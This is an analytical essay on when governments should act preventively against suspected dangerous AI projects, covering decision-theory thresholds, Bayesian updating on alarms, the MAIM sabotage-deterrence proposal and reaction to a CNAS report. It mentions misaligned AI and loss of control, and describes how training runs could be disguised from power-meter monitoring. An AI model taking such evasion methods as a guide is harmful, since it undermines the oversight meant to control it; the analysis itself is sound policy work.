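# False alarms and missed threats in preventive action against AI projects

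## Preventive action against AI projects and the two ways to get it wrong

Preventive action aims to stop a danger that may grow later, before any attack or disaster is imminent. Governments have debated it for decades in connection with nuclear weapons programmes. More recently, researchers and former officials have begun to debate it for AI projects, meaning organised efforts to build a powerful AI system, including their people, computing hardware and models. Some of them fear that such a project could end in catastrophe because its developers lose control of the system or its owner uses it to dominate everyone else. Anyone who fears this about somebody else's project must decide whether to stop it before anyone can prove the danger, and can get this wrong in two ways. A false alarm is action against a project that would have done no catastrophic harm, and a missed threat is a failure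 to act against a project that does lead to catastrophe.

Suppose a government learns that a company in a rival state has ordered several hundred thousand advanced AI chips, and satellite photographs show a large new building beside a power station. The company says it will rent out the computing power, as cloud providers do. The government's analysts suspect an attempt to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), which Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes as a system that exceeds human capabilities in every strategically important domain. The photographs can't settle the matter, because both purposes require the same chips and about as much electricity, and the company could switch from one to the other without changing the building.

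### Four ways the case can end

The government can act or wait, and the project may or may not be dangerous. The losses in the table below are invented for illustration. They assume that the catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 units, that acting causes a loss of 50 whether or not the project is dangerous, and that acting prevents the catastrophe half the time.

| | The project would lead to catastrophe | The project would do no catastrophic harm |
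|---|---|---|
| The government acts | Justified action: 550 on average | False alarm: 50 |
| The government waits | Missed threat: 1,000 | Justified restraint: 0 |

Even when acting is justified, the expected loss is large. The government loses 50 by acting, and half the time the catastrophe happens anyway, which adds an expected loss of 500. The 50 is an underestimate because it leaves out the chance that acting starts a war.

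A missed threat has the largest number in the table, but a policy of always acting when in doubt is justified only if enough of the suspicious projects are dangerous. If nearly all of them are harmless, the government repeatedly bears the losses from false alarms and hardly ever prevents anything. The break-even probability is the probability of danger above which acting has a lower expected loss than waiting, and it depends on the figures in all four cells.

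The labels "false alarm" and "missed threat" describe what the project really was, which the government did not know when it chose. A government can have excellent evidence, act on it sensibly and still end up with a false alarm. Everyone notices a missed threat, but a government may never learn that it acted on a false alarm, because nobody can observe what a wrecked project would have become, and its owners will always say it was a cloud service.

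### Prevention and preemption

Preemptive action targets a danger believed to be imminent. In the nuclear case, the difference between prevention and preemption is roughly the difference between bombing a half-built reactor and bombing a missile while its crew is fuelling it. The line is harder to draw for AI. A government is plainly acting preventively if it moves against its rival when the chips are on order, and preemptively if it moves when it believes the rival's system will slip out of control within days. In the months or years between those points, the danger may be growing, and nobody outside the project can say how fast.

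As a danger comes closer, the evidence for it usually improves, but the time for nonviolent measures runs out. A government that acts early can still ask questions and wait for answers, but it must rely on evidence such as order books and photographs. If it waits, it may know much more but have only violent options left. Writers on AI often call early action preemptive, which implies that the threat is imminent and makes the evidence sound better than it is.

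### Two different fears

The government in the example could fear misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. It could also fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state racing for superiority endangers every state if it loses control of its AI, and endangers its rivals if it keeps control of a highly capable one. On that view, rivals have cause for alarm in both cases.

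The fears lead to different verdicts on the same project, though, because better safety work reduces the fear of misalignment but can increase the fear of dominance. If the company's engineers have completely solved the problem of making their system do as they intend, someone worried about misalignment would consider the project the safest in the world, and sabotaging it a false alarm. Someone worried about dominance may find it the most frightening project, because its owner will have a superintelligent system that follows orders.

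The remedies differ as well. Developers have good reason to want to know if their own system is misaligned, since they would be among its victims, so a well-supported warning might be enough to make them stop. Allies would share the worry. A government that fears dominance has no such common ground with the project's owner. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

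Analysts disagree about how seriously to take the fear of dominance. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea that whoever first built artificial general intelligence (AGI) would seize lasting dominance became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, along with the beliefs that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines AGI as AI with human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks and argues that building it would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. Its owner would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military capability and influence, and might not be able to do so at a reasonable cost. The disagreement is partly about different systems, since Hendrycks and his co-authors have in mind AI vastly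 better than people. But if CNAS is right that capability turns into power slowly, a rival has longer to respond after a breakthrough, and the case for acting early on thin evidence is weaker.

### The range of responses, and who chooses among them

A worried government has several options short of a military strike. The mildest is to ask, through diplomats or between companies, what the project is for. Inspection goes further: outsiders examine the site, its records or its software, usually with the owner's consent. Next come export limits, which deny the project chips or the machines for making them. A court or regulator can order a project suspended, but only within its own jurisdiction, so this option is unavailable when the project belongs to a rival state that has made no agreement to allow it. The most severe options are sabotage and, finally, military attack. A mistaken inquiry causes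 some embarrassment, but a mistaken strike may start a war, so the amount of evidence required depends on the action.

Actors other than states might also face this choice. A coalition can pool what its members know, although it may take longer to agree. A developer that suspects a competitor cannot lawfully sabotage it, but can ask questions, publish a warning, report its suspicions to a government or suspend its own work. An AI system acting for people might also be involved. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest, as a speculative possibility, AI inspectors that examine code on site and report only whether a facility is creating new destabilising models, so that no human visitor learns its secrets. Officials could use that report as evidence when deciding how to respond, but if software carried out the response by itself, each false alarm would lead to action without human review.

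### The MAIM proposal

The best-known proposal for preventive action against AI projects is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, under which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, put it forward in March 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the superpowers are already in a similar position because large data centres are so exposed to spies, hackers and missiles. In their view, a state should expect rivals to disable its project before it nears completion.

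Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of escalation that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to broader hostilities. They consider the physical attacks probably unnecessary. Most of their practical advice is about keeping the standoff from becoming a war. Each side should make its ladder known in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a wider conflict. States should build large data centres far from cities and not fortify them, because a rumour of a hardened site could cause panic. They should keep chips away from rogue actors through export licensing and checks on where the chips end up. They should also use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections, which would help them tell a destabilising project from a data centre that only runs consumer AI services.

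The proposal relies heavily on this last piece of advice, which answers the problem in the opening example. According to the proposal, a state can expect to lose its project if even one rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk, whether or not it does. Without inspections, the regime has no dependable way to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones.

In a September 2025 reply to critics of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja report that Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence about a rival's progress, and that Jason Ross Arnold raised similar worries about poor visibility and sudden jumps in capability. They reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, and that escalation ladders, dialogue and verification would reduce them. This is partly fair, since a frightened government might turn to sabotage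 even without a doctrine. But a doctrine that presents sabotage as the normal and expected response makes it easier to act on a weak suspicion. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections, which means states would be able to threaten sabotage before they had the means to target it well.

Another objection is that MAIM lacks red lines, meaning clear thresholds that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it has at least one, the "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human researchers. David Abecassis argues that such a process could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most projections, and that states can agree on earlier thresholds if those projections prove wrong.

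Whether MAIM is preemptive or preventive depends on how this disagreement is resolved. Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They reserve "preventive war" for a war that a state with a weak AI programme might start once it had lost hope of disrupting its rivals. The original paper, however, uses the phrase "preventive sabotage", and an operation against a training run many months from any catastrophe is prevention in the sense used here. If Abecassis is right, waiting for the recursion to begin would be too late, so a state would have to act earlier and on poorer evidence. Acting earlier makes a missed threat less likely but a false alarm more likely.

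### The CNAS report and the reaction to it

The question moved closer to government planning on 27 August 2026, when CNAS published its report, whose lead author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official. The report recommends that American policymakers simulate a crisis to work out when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI, opening diplomatic channels with China on the subject, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which relays South China Morning Post reporting, Stokes also wants Washington to start assessing what intelligence it would need to justify increasingly aggressive measures. It is a good idea to settle this standard of proof before a crisis.

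Such exercises have a precedent in RAND's "Day After AGI" series, which *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes. Participants act as the senior committee of the National Security Council. A simulated National Security Advisor leads them through an invented crisis, and they recommend a response for the US government.

However, the passages on force drew the attention. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as considering sabotage, by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and then a final option, destroying things with missiles and bombs, which he says would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". Headlines turned this into a proposal to bomb. Even the OECD's monitor of AI incidents has a machine-written entry titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), although the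 entry adds that no incident has occurred. CNAS's listed recommendations call for an exercise rather than an attack, though rehearsing an option makes it more available to a government.

Chinese commentators took the passages as a threat. On 4 September the news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose headline calls the idea extremely reckless, carried the complaint that the passages used a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, and pushed technological competition towards a hot war. A commentary in the state-run Global Times called the idea a "preemptive strike", stressed that both countries have nuclear weapons, and warned that the global digital order will collapse once governments can label any supercomputer, chip plant or power grid a strategic threat. Despite the heated language, the underlying objection is about false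 alarms, because almost any large computing site would fit the description.

Stokes and his critics also start from different premises. CNAS stipulates that AGI is imminent or already exists, and makes no judgement about whether it will emerge. That is a reasonable way to explore consequences, but it sets aside how probable the danger is, which a government would have to estimate before acting. TechRadar asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether the same reasoning would entitle China to bomb American data centres.

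Talk of strikes goes well beyond one think tank. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall says he hears quiet talk in war colleges and military journals, and louder talk from Silicon Valley, of bombing data centres to solve the AGI problem. He calls this irresponsible, and he expects preemptive war to become more tempting as governments come to believe that AGI could bring a permanent advantage. Iran has already hit Amazon data centres with missiles, though for other reasons.

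Meanwhile, according to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. CISS, the international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in an undated paper that some of the most serious risks of advanced AI cross borders and that no country can manage them alone. That argument fits the risk of misaligned AI, where the same accident would harm both countries, but it is less relevant to a government that fears the other side's project will succeed.

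## How likely a threat must be before acting is worth its cost

Stokes wants Washington to work out in advance how much intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures. One way to set that standard is to compare the expected losses from acting and from waiting, multiplying each possible loss by its probability. The two expected losses are equal at the break-even probability, p*.

### Deriving the threshold

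Let p be the probability that the project is dangerous. In the invented example, the catastrophe would cause a loss L of 1,000, acting has a cost C of 50, and the probability e that acting prevents the catastrophe is one half.

A government that waits loses L with probability p, so its expected loss is pL. A government that acts pays C for certain. With probability p the project is dangerous, and in a share 1 − e of those cases the action fails and the catastrophe happens anyway. The expected loss from acting is therefore C + p(1 − e)L, and acting is better when

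C + p(1 − e)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL. The left side is the price of acting, and the right side is the expected loss that acting removes. Dividing by eL gives the break-even probability:

p* = C / (eL)

In the example, the threshold is 50 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 10%. At that probability the government expects to lose 100 whether it acts or waits. At 20% it expects to lose 200 by waiting and 150 by acting, so it should act. At 5% it expects to lose 50 by waiting and 75 by acting, so it should wait.

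Textbooks usually write the same threshold in terms of the two errors. A false alarm costs 50 more than justified restraint. A missed threat costs 1,000, but acting would have cost 550 on average, so the net cost of the miss is 450. The threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs, or 50 / (50 + 450), which is 10% again. The two forms always agree because the net cost of a miss is eL − C, and adding C gives eL. Since a miss here is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the government can accept up to nine false alarms for every dangerous project it acts against.

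Judging a decision by its expected loss comes from statistical decision theory, which the mathematician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Weather forecasters have long used a simple version of the threshold, in which a farmer should protect his crop if the chance of frost exceeds the cost of protection divided by the value it would save. In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer applied a version that accounts for both kinds of error to medicine, in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article about treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. They weighed the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease against the benefit of treating someone who does. For example, a surgeon who suspects appendicitis must weigh the harm of removing a healthy appendix against the risk that the patient will die if an inflamed one is left in.

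A surgeon knows from thousands of earlier operations roughly how often surgery succeeds and how often it harms the patient. A government that suspects an AI project is dangerous has no such records and must guess how often intervention would succeed or do harm, so it matters a great deal how much a wrong guess would change the threshold for acting.

### When acting seldom works

The threshold depends as much on the chance of success as on the size of the catastrophe, because e and L are multiplied together. If acting works only one time in ten, p* rises from 10% to 50%. If it works one time in twenty, p* reaches 100%, since acting then removes at most 50 units of expected loss and costs 50. Below one in twenty, the government would do better to leave the project alone and spend its money on defences or diplomacy, even if it were certain that the project would end in catastrophe.

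Someone who wants to justify force therefore has to argue both that the danger is real and that force will work. A project behind thick concrete, with military guards and a secret budget, looks more like a bid for superintelligence than a cloud service does, but it is also harder to destroy. The same features can raise p and lower e, so stronger evidence of danger might not strengthen the case for a strike.

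### Adding the risk that acting causes a catastrophe

So far the cost of acting, C, has been a fixed 50 units. But a government that attacks a nuclear power's data centres also risks a nuclear war. Let q be the chance that acting itself sets off a catastrophe as large as the one feared. The cost of acting then becomes 50 + qL. If q is 2%, the cost is 70 units, and p*, the probability above which acting is worth its cost, rises from 10% to 14%.

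The seemingly small increase matters much more as the stakes grow. The table uses the same illustrative figures and changes only the size of the catastrophe.

| Loss if the catastrophe happens | p* if acting carries no risk of war | p* if q is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 4.01% |

Without q, a hundredfold increase in the loss cuts the threshold by a factor of a hundred. With q, the threshold settles near 4% and goes no lower. Writing out the formula shows why:

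p* = 50 / (eL) + q / e

The first term shrinks towards zero as L grows. The second term doesn't contain L, so it stays at 0.02 / 0.5, or 4%. Acting lowers the chance of catastrophe by p × e and raises it by q. When p is 4% and e is one half, both changes are two percentage points, so they cancel out however bad the catastrophe would be. High stakes therefore can't justify acting on a tiny suspicion if the action has its own chance of causing something equally bad.

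The 14% threshold is slightly too high, because a world already ruined by nuclear war can't also be lost to AI. Correcting for this overlap lowers it to 13.7%, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty about any of the inputs.

How bad the war would be matters much more. If a government thinks a nuclear war would be a tenth as bad as the AI catastrophe it fears, it should treat a 2% chance of war like a 0.2% chance of that catastrophe, and the floor drops from 4% to 0.4%. Delaney makes a similar comparison without the algebra. He thinks avoiding escalation comes first if a nuclear winter would be bad enough and sabotage makes one likely enough. But he thinks forcing a slowdown is imperative, even at some risk of escalation, if researchers have almost no hope of solving alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) without a long pause.

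The government should also count only the war risk that acting adds. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a race to superintelligence itself invites conflict. If they are right, waiting also carries some risk of war, so q, the added risk, is smaller than the total chance of war after a strike.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a comparable threshold for a nuclear first strike. It concerns the value V* that a state must place on victory before striking pays:

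V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the cost of nuclear war and I is a cost the attacker bears in any case. The threshold rises with D, just as p* rises with q. In the same paper's model of a race to AGI, the side that comes second has no credible second strike, and the cost of a disaster has no effect on the threshold for deploying the system. An attack on a data centre is closer to the nuclear case, because it leaves the victim's missiles intact.

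A government deciding whether to pause its own project has a simpler problem, because it can be fairly sure that the project will stop, and nobody will retaliate. A rival may still pull ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this choice. In the model, a state pauses when the potential harm from an unaligned superintelligence outweighs what it expects to gain from the race, and in some conditions even a frontrunner with a high chance of winning prefers to pause. The paper sets the risk of catastrophe at 15%, based on expert surveys. A footnote says this figure is subject to significant model uncertainty.

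In the illustrative example, the threshold is 14%, so a probability of 15% would just justify acting against someone else's project. If e were 40% instead of 50%, the threshold would be 17.5% and the government should wait. The 15% also refers to the transition to superintelligence in general, so the probability for a particular building that might hold a cloud service must be lower.

### Would sabotage or strikes stop an AI project?

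Nobody has measured e for an attack on an AI project, so analysts argue from the way companies build their systems.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible now. Developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to hide underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Security at most laboratories is lax enough for a well-resourced state to get at their information. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and a powerful state could block them for months or years. Developers could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from their research, so a threat of sabotage may slow a project even if nobody carries it out.

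They also hope only that MAIM will hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. Even a rival determined to build superintelligence might choose less risky methods if it knew which ones would provoke sabotage. If it hardened its sites and refused to talk, other states would learn something about its intentions. These are benefits, but e measures the chance that the catastrophe never happens, and a few years' delay does not guarantee that.

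Sceptics doubt that an attack would even delay an AI project. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that nuclear weapons devastate their targets with very high probability, while nobody knows how well an attack on an AI project would work. Cyberattacks alone may not be enough. The owner can rebuild a data centre, move the training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it in a bunker. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. The alternative is to strike data centres, but the two leading AI powers, China and the United States, both have nuclear weapons.

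Cyberattacks may also carry nuclear risk. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity. But they add that a government might accept the risk of war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that its rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

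In his later analysis, Delaney estimates probabilities for the case in which China tries to stop an American project. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If it did, he gives about a 60% chance that China would take actions that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

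That 25% includes the chance that China never tries, so it isn't an estimate of e. A closer figure would assume that China attacks. Delaney's 60% is the chance that China both attacks and achieves the delay, so the chance of the delay given an attack must be at least 60%. Multiplying by the 60% chance that the United States then backs down gives at least 36%. If backing down were enough to avert the catastrophe, an e of 36% would put p* at about 14% in the illustrative example, or 19% with a 2% risk of war. These are one analyst's rough judgements about one pair of countries, but they suggest that the example's assumption of one half is not absurdly high or low for a six-month delay, though it looks optimistic for a permanent stop.

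Delaney's list of possible attacks also shows why a government can't choose e and q separately. It ranges from cyberattacks and cut cables to a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could set AI development back by years. The pulse might well be the most effective measure, but it would also be among the most likely to start a nuclear war. A weaker measure can therefore have a lower threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cyber operation costs 5, works one time in ten and carries a 0.1% chance of war. Its p* is 6 / 100, or 6%, less than half the 14% for a strike that works five times as often.

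### Why the odds may get worse

MAIM describes a vulnerability that exists today but may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that better algorithms, better hardware and training across many sites will eventually let developers push past the current frontier without big data centres. Better surveillance could also make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. States that wanted to keep up the threat would then have only missiles left, and using them would risk nuclear escalation. In the formula, the options with a low q would stop working, leaving only those with a high q.

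Attackers may also run out of methods. Barnett and Scher (2025) raise this problem in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants an international halt to dangerous AI development. They ask whether repeated sabotage is viable, since each side will strengthen its defences and use up its tricks. They also note that a large training run might be relatively easy to sabotage, while a small amount of further training on an existing model could be very hard to detect in time.

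Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures on several kinds of risk. In a world much like the present one, they rate the risk of losing control of AI as high and the risk of war as medium. In a world where states deter each other by threatening sabotage, they rate the risk of losing control as medium and the risk of war as high. These are broad judgements by people who favour a different policy, but they describe the trade-off that the formula measures, in which sabotage makes losing control less likely and war more likely.

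### What a delay is worth

A successful attack may only postpone the danger, so e is the chance that acting delays the project multiplied by the chance that the delay averts the catastrophe. If acting delays the project four times in five, and the delay averts the catastrophe in a quarter of those cases, e is 20%. In the example, p* is then 25%, or 35% with a 2% risk of war.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Someone who fears misaligned AI hopes that researchers will solve the alignment problem in the meantime. Barnett and Scher think this could take decades, which makes a six-month delay nearly worthless on its own. Someone who fears a rival's dominance may get more from six months, if that is long enough to catch up. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis writes that the proposal relies on a key assumption that states can detect and interrupt a project at some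 level of AI progress, and that doing so at that point forestalls smarter-than-human systems. If progress continues elsewhere, a state's operations may not be justified even if they all succeed.

Delay might even add to the danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models what happens when developers slow down under an agreement. It treats catastrophe as a hazard, meaning the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. Part of that hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, so a longer wait adds months of exposure. Safety knowledge may also grow in the meantime and make development less dangerous, so whether delay reduces the total risk depends on which effect is larger. The stock of computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a laboratory that pauses reaches each later level of capability with more of it. Unlike an agreement, sabotage destroys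 or disables equipment, but the victim will also be buying more chips, and it will have less reason than before to use them for safety.

The reasoning so far assumes that the government acts now. If it waits, its chances of success also change, since a project that is easy to stop this year may be impossible to stop next year.

### Can anyone estimate these numbers?

One objection is that nobody knows p, e or q, since no one has yet built a superintelligence and there is no public record of a state sabotaging an AI project to prevent one. The political scientist James Fearon goes further, asking in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues how anyone can constructively define something that "by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of". Rendall and colleagues take this as his reason for discounting the threat, and they object that a threat should not be dismissed because it is hard to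 conceive of.

They are right about that, but they don't give a number. They admit it seems very hard to predict how superintelligence will affect international relations. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who concluded in a 2023 review of the evidence that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. So p could fall anywhere in a very wide range, and the range is even wider for a particular suspicious building.

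The usual answer to the objection is that every decision implies values for these quantities, whether or not anybody writes them down. A government acts as if p is above its threshold when it strikes and below it when it waits. Writing the numbers down can expose a contradiction. Suppose a government accepts the illustrative costs and the 2% risk of war, and strikes a project that it thinks has a one in twenty chance of being dangerous. The strike would then have to work 140% of the time to be worthwhile, which is impossible, so the government must believe something it hasn't admitted. It might believe, for instance, that the catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as it said, or that the project is about three times as likely to be dangerous.

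A government can't avoid the estimates by refusing to make them, but that doesn't make the estimates reliable. An official who wants a strike can put the risk of nuclear war at 0.5%, a colleague who opposes it can put it at 5%, and neither can prove the other wrong. A single figure for p* can then make a guess look like a measurement.

Using ranges is more honest than using single estimates, and it can still settle some cases. Suppose C and L keep their illustrative values, e is between 10% and 60%, and q is between 0.5% and 5%. The threshold then ranges from about 9% to 100%. Anyone who puts the danger at 5% should wait, wherever e and q fall within those ranges. Someone who puts it at 40% can't decide without better estimates of e and q, and more spying on the suspicious building may not help much.

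A government can study e without access to its rival's secrets. It can find out how quickly its own companies could replace a wrecked data centre, and whether their engineers could finish a training run on the remaining chips.

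## How much an alarm should change the estimate

In the illustrative example, a government should act against a project once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 10%. The government usually starts with only a rough idea of how common dangerous projects are. Then an inspector, a satellite analyst or a defector raises an alarm about a particular project. Bayes' rule determines how much the alarm should raise the estimate for that project.

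### Base rates

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the government can send inspectors who flag 90% of dangerous projects (the detection rate) and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones (the false-alarm rate). When the inspectors flag a project, the government needs to know how likely that project is to be dangerous. This probability can differ from the 90% detection rate, which is the chance of an alarm if the project is dangerous.

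To work out how likely a flagged project is to be dangerous, the government also needs the base rate, which is the share of projects of this kind that are dangerous, estimated before considering evidence about the particular project. If the base rate is 5%, then 50 of every 1,000 projects are dangerous, and the inspectors flag 45 of them. They also flag 95 of the 950 harmless projects. Of the 140 flagged projects, 45 are dangerous, or 32%. That is well above the 10% threshold, so the government should act.

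If the base rate is 1%, only ten of the 1,000 projects are dangerous and the inspectors flag nine. They also flag 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Nine of the 108 flagged projects are dangerous, or 8%, so the same alarm from the same inspectors no longer justifies acting. In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f:

P(dangerous, given an alarm) = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Even at the lower base rate, an alarm raises the estimated probability of danger eightfold, to 8%. That would justify the hypothetical cyber operation, which has a 6% threshold.

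The same arithmetic applies to programs that detect AI-written text. In an example from *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a detector examines 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. It flags 95 of those and 495 (5%) of the human-written essays, so about 16% of the essays it flags are AI-written. If AI had written half of the essays, that figure would be 95%.

### Likelihood ratios and the choice of comparison

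Odds make the calculation quicker. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the project is dangerous than if it is harmless. For an alarm from the inspectors it is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Bayes' rule then becomes a single multiplication:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The alarm has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it multiplies the odds by 9. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, which become 9 to 19. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, which become 9 to 99. The 10% threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Reaching it takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 from a base rate of 5% and 11 from a base rate of 1%, so the alarm is more than strong enough in the first case and slightly too weak in the second. It is just strong enough at a base rate of about 1.2%.

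Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous AI projects, and it depends heavily on which projects the government uses for comparison. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts. If one in 1,000 of these hosts a dangerous project, an alarm raises the probability from 0.1% to only 0.9%. If the government instead compares the project with a dozen leading AI laboratories and supposes that one of them is dangerous, the same alarm raises the probability from 8% to 45%. Officials can choose whichever comparison supports the decision they want, so they should debate the comparison openly before they debate the alarm.

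Governments also need to know how many projects their agencies have examined. If each harmless project has a 10% chance of triggering an alarm, inspectors who check 50 harmless projects should expect five false alarms. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. An agency that reports one suspicious project after checking 50 has therefore found fewer than it should expect even if none is dangerous.

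### Trading one error for the other

Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s, drawing on wartime work on radar, and David Green and John Swets set out its use in psychology in a 1966 textbook. A radar operator had to decide whether a faint mark on the screen was an aircraft or noise. The theory's central idea is that both produce marks of varying strength and the two ranges overlap, so the operator must choose how strong a mark has to be before he raises the alarm.

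The inspectors face the same choice. Suppose they score each project for suspiciousness, and the scores of dangerous and harmless projects form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The middle row of the table below shows the inspection already described. The other rows show the same inspectors with a lower and a higher bar for raising the alarm.

| Score needed for an alarm | Dangerous projects flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Chance that a flagged project is dangerous, at a 5% base rate | Same, at a 1% base rate |
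|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 30% | 15% | 3% |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 32% | 8% |
| High | 59% | 1% | 76% | 37% |

With the high bar, an alarm justifies acting even at a base rate of 1%, but the inspectors miss 41% of dangerous projects instead of 10%. Lowering the bar catches nearly all the dangerous projects but also flags almost a third of the harmless ones. The bar is best set so that a project scoring exactly at it has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The bar should therefore be higher when dangerous projects are rarer and lower when a missed threat would be worse.

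Reducing both errors at once requires evidence that separates the two groups better. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, for example, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre's electricity use and tried to tell whether it was training a large model or running finished models for users. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between computing at high power and exchanging results at low power. Running models for users produces no such steady rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method caught at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 96.

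Kimpson and his co-authors then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective, which varied the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Watching for longer, though, made up for the disguise without adding false alarms. Over a full day, the meter caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, a developer using the disguise also needed 93% to 267% more computing power to train a model equally well.

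These results come from simulated power readings, and the method requires a meter at a site the government already knows about. Other machines whose power use follows a similar cycle would cause false alarms. The method also detects training, which many harmless companies do. Suppose 80% of dangerous projects and 40% of harmless ones run large training jobs. Even a meter that detected training perfectly would then give a likelihood ratio of 2, just short of the 2.1 the government needs at a 5% base rate.

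### What outsiders can see of a rival's project

MAIM relies on states watching each other closely enough to know which projects to sabotage. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold explains why this is hard. In his example of a false alarm, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead, and set sabotage in motion, but the chips are for a nationwide cloud computing scheme. In his example of a missed threat, American spies fail to notice that China has adopted a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

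Arnold argues that MAIM depends too much on chips, computing power and data centres, which are unreliable proxies for progress. Cloud providers need them too, so the likelihood ratio of this evidence is close to 1. If 90% of dangerous projects and 60% of harmless large data centres placed orders of a given size, seeing such an order would multiply the odds of a dangerous project by only 1.5.

Progress can also come from better algorithms, new model designs or ways of learning from less data, none of which satellites can photograph. Arnold points to DeepSeek-R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent considerably less and used much less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The case is good evidence that a modest stock of chips doesn't rule out an advanced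 project. It is weaker evidence that a rival could pull ahead in secret, because R1 roughly matched a model OpenAI had already released, and DeepSeek published it for anyone to download.

Public releases can mislead too, since developers hold back some of their best work. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and would stay unreleased for months. A government that looked only at a project's public products would see an older and weaker system.

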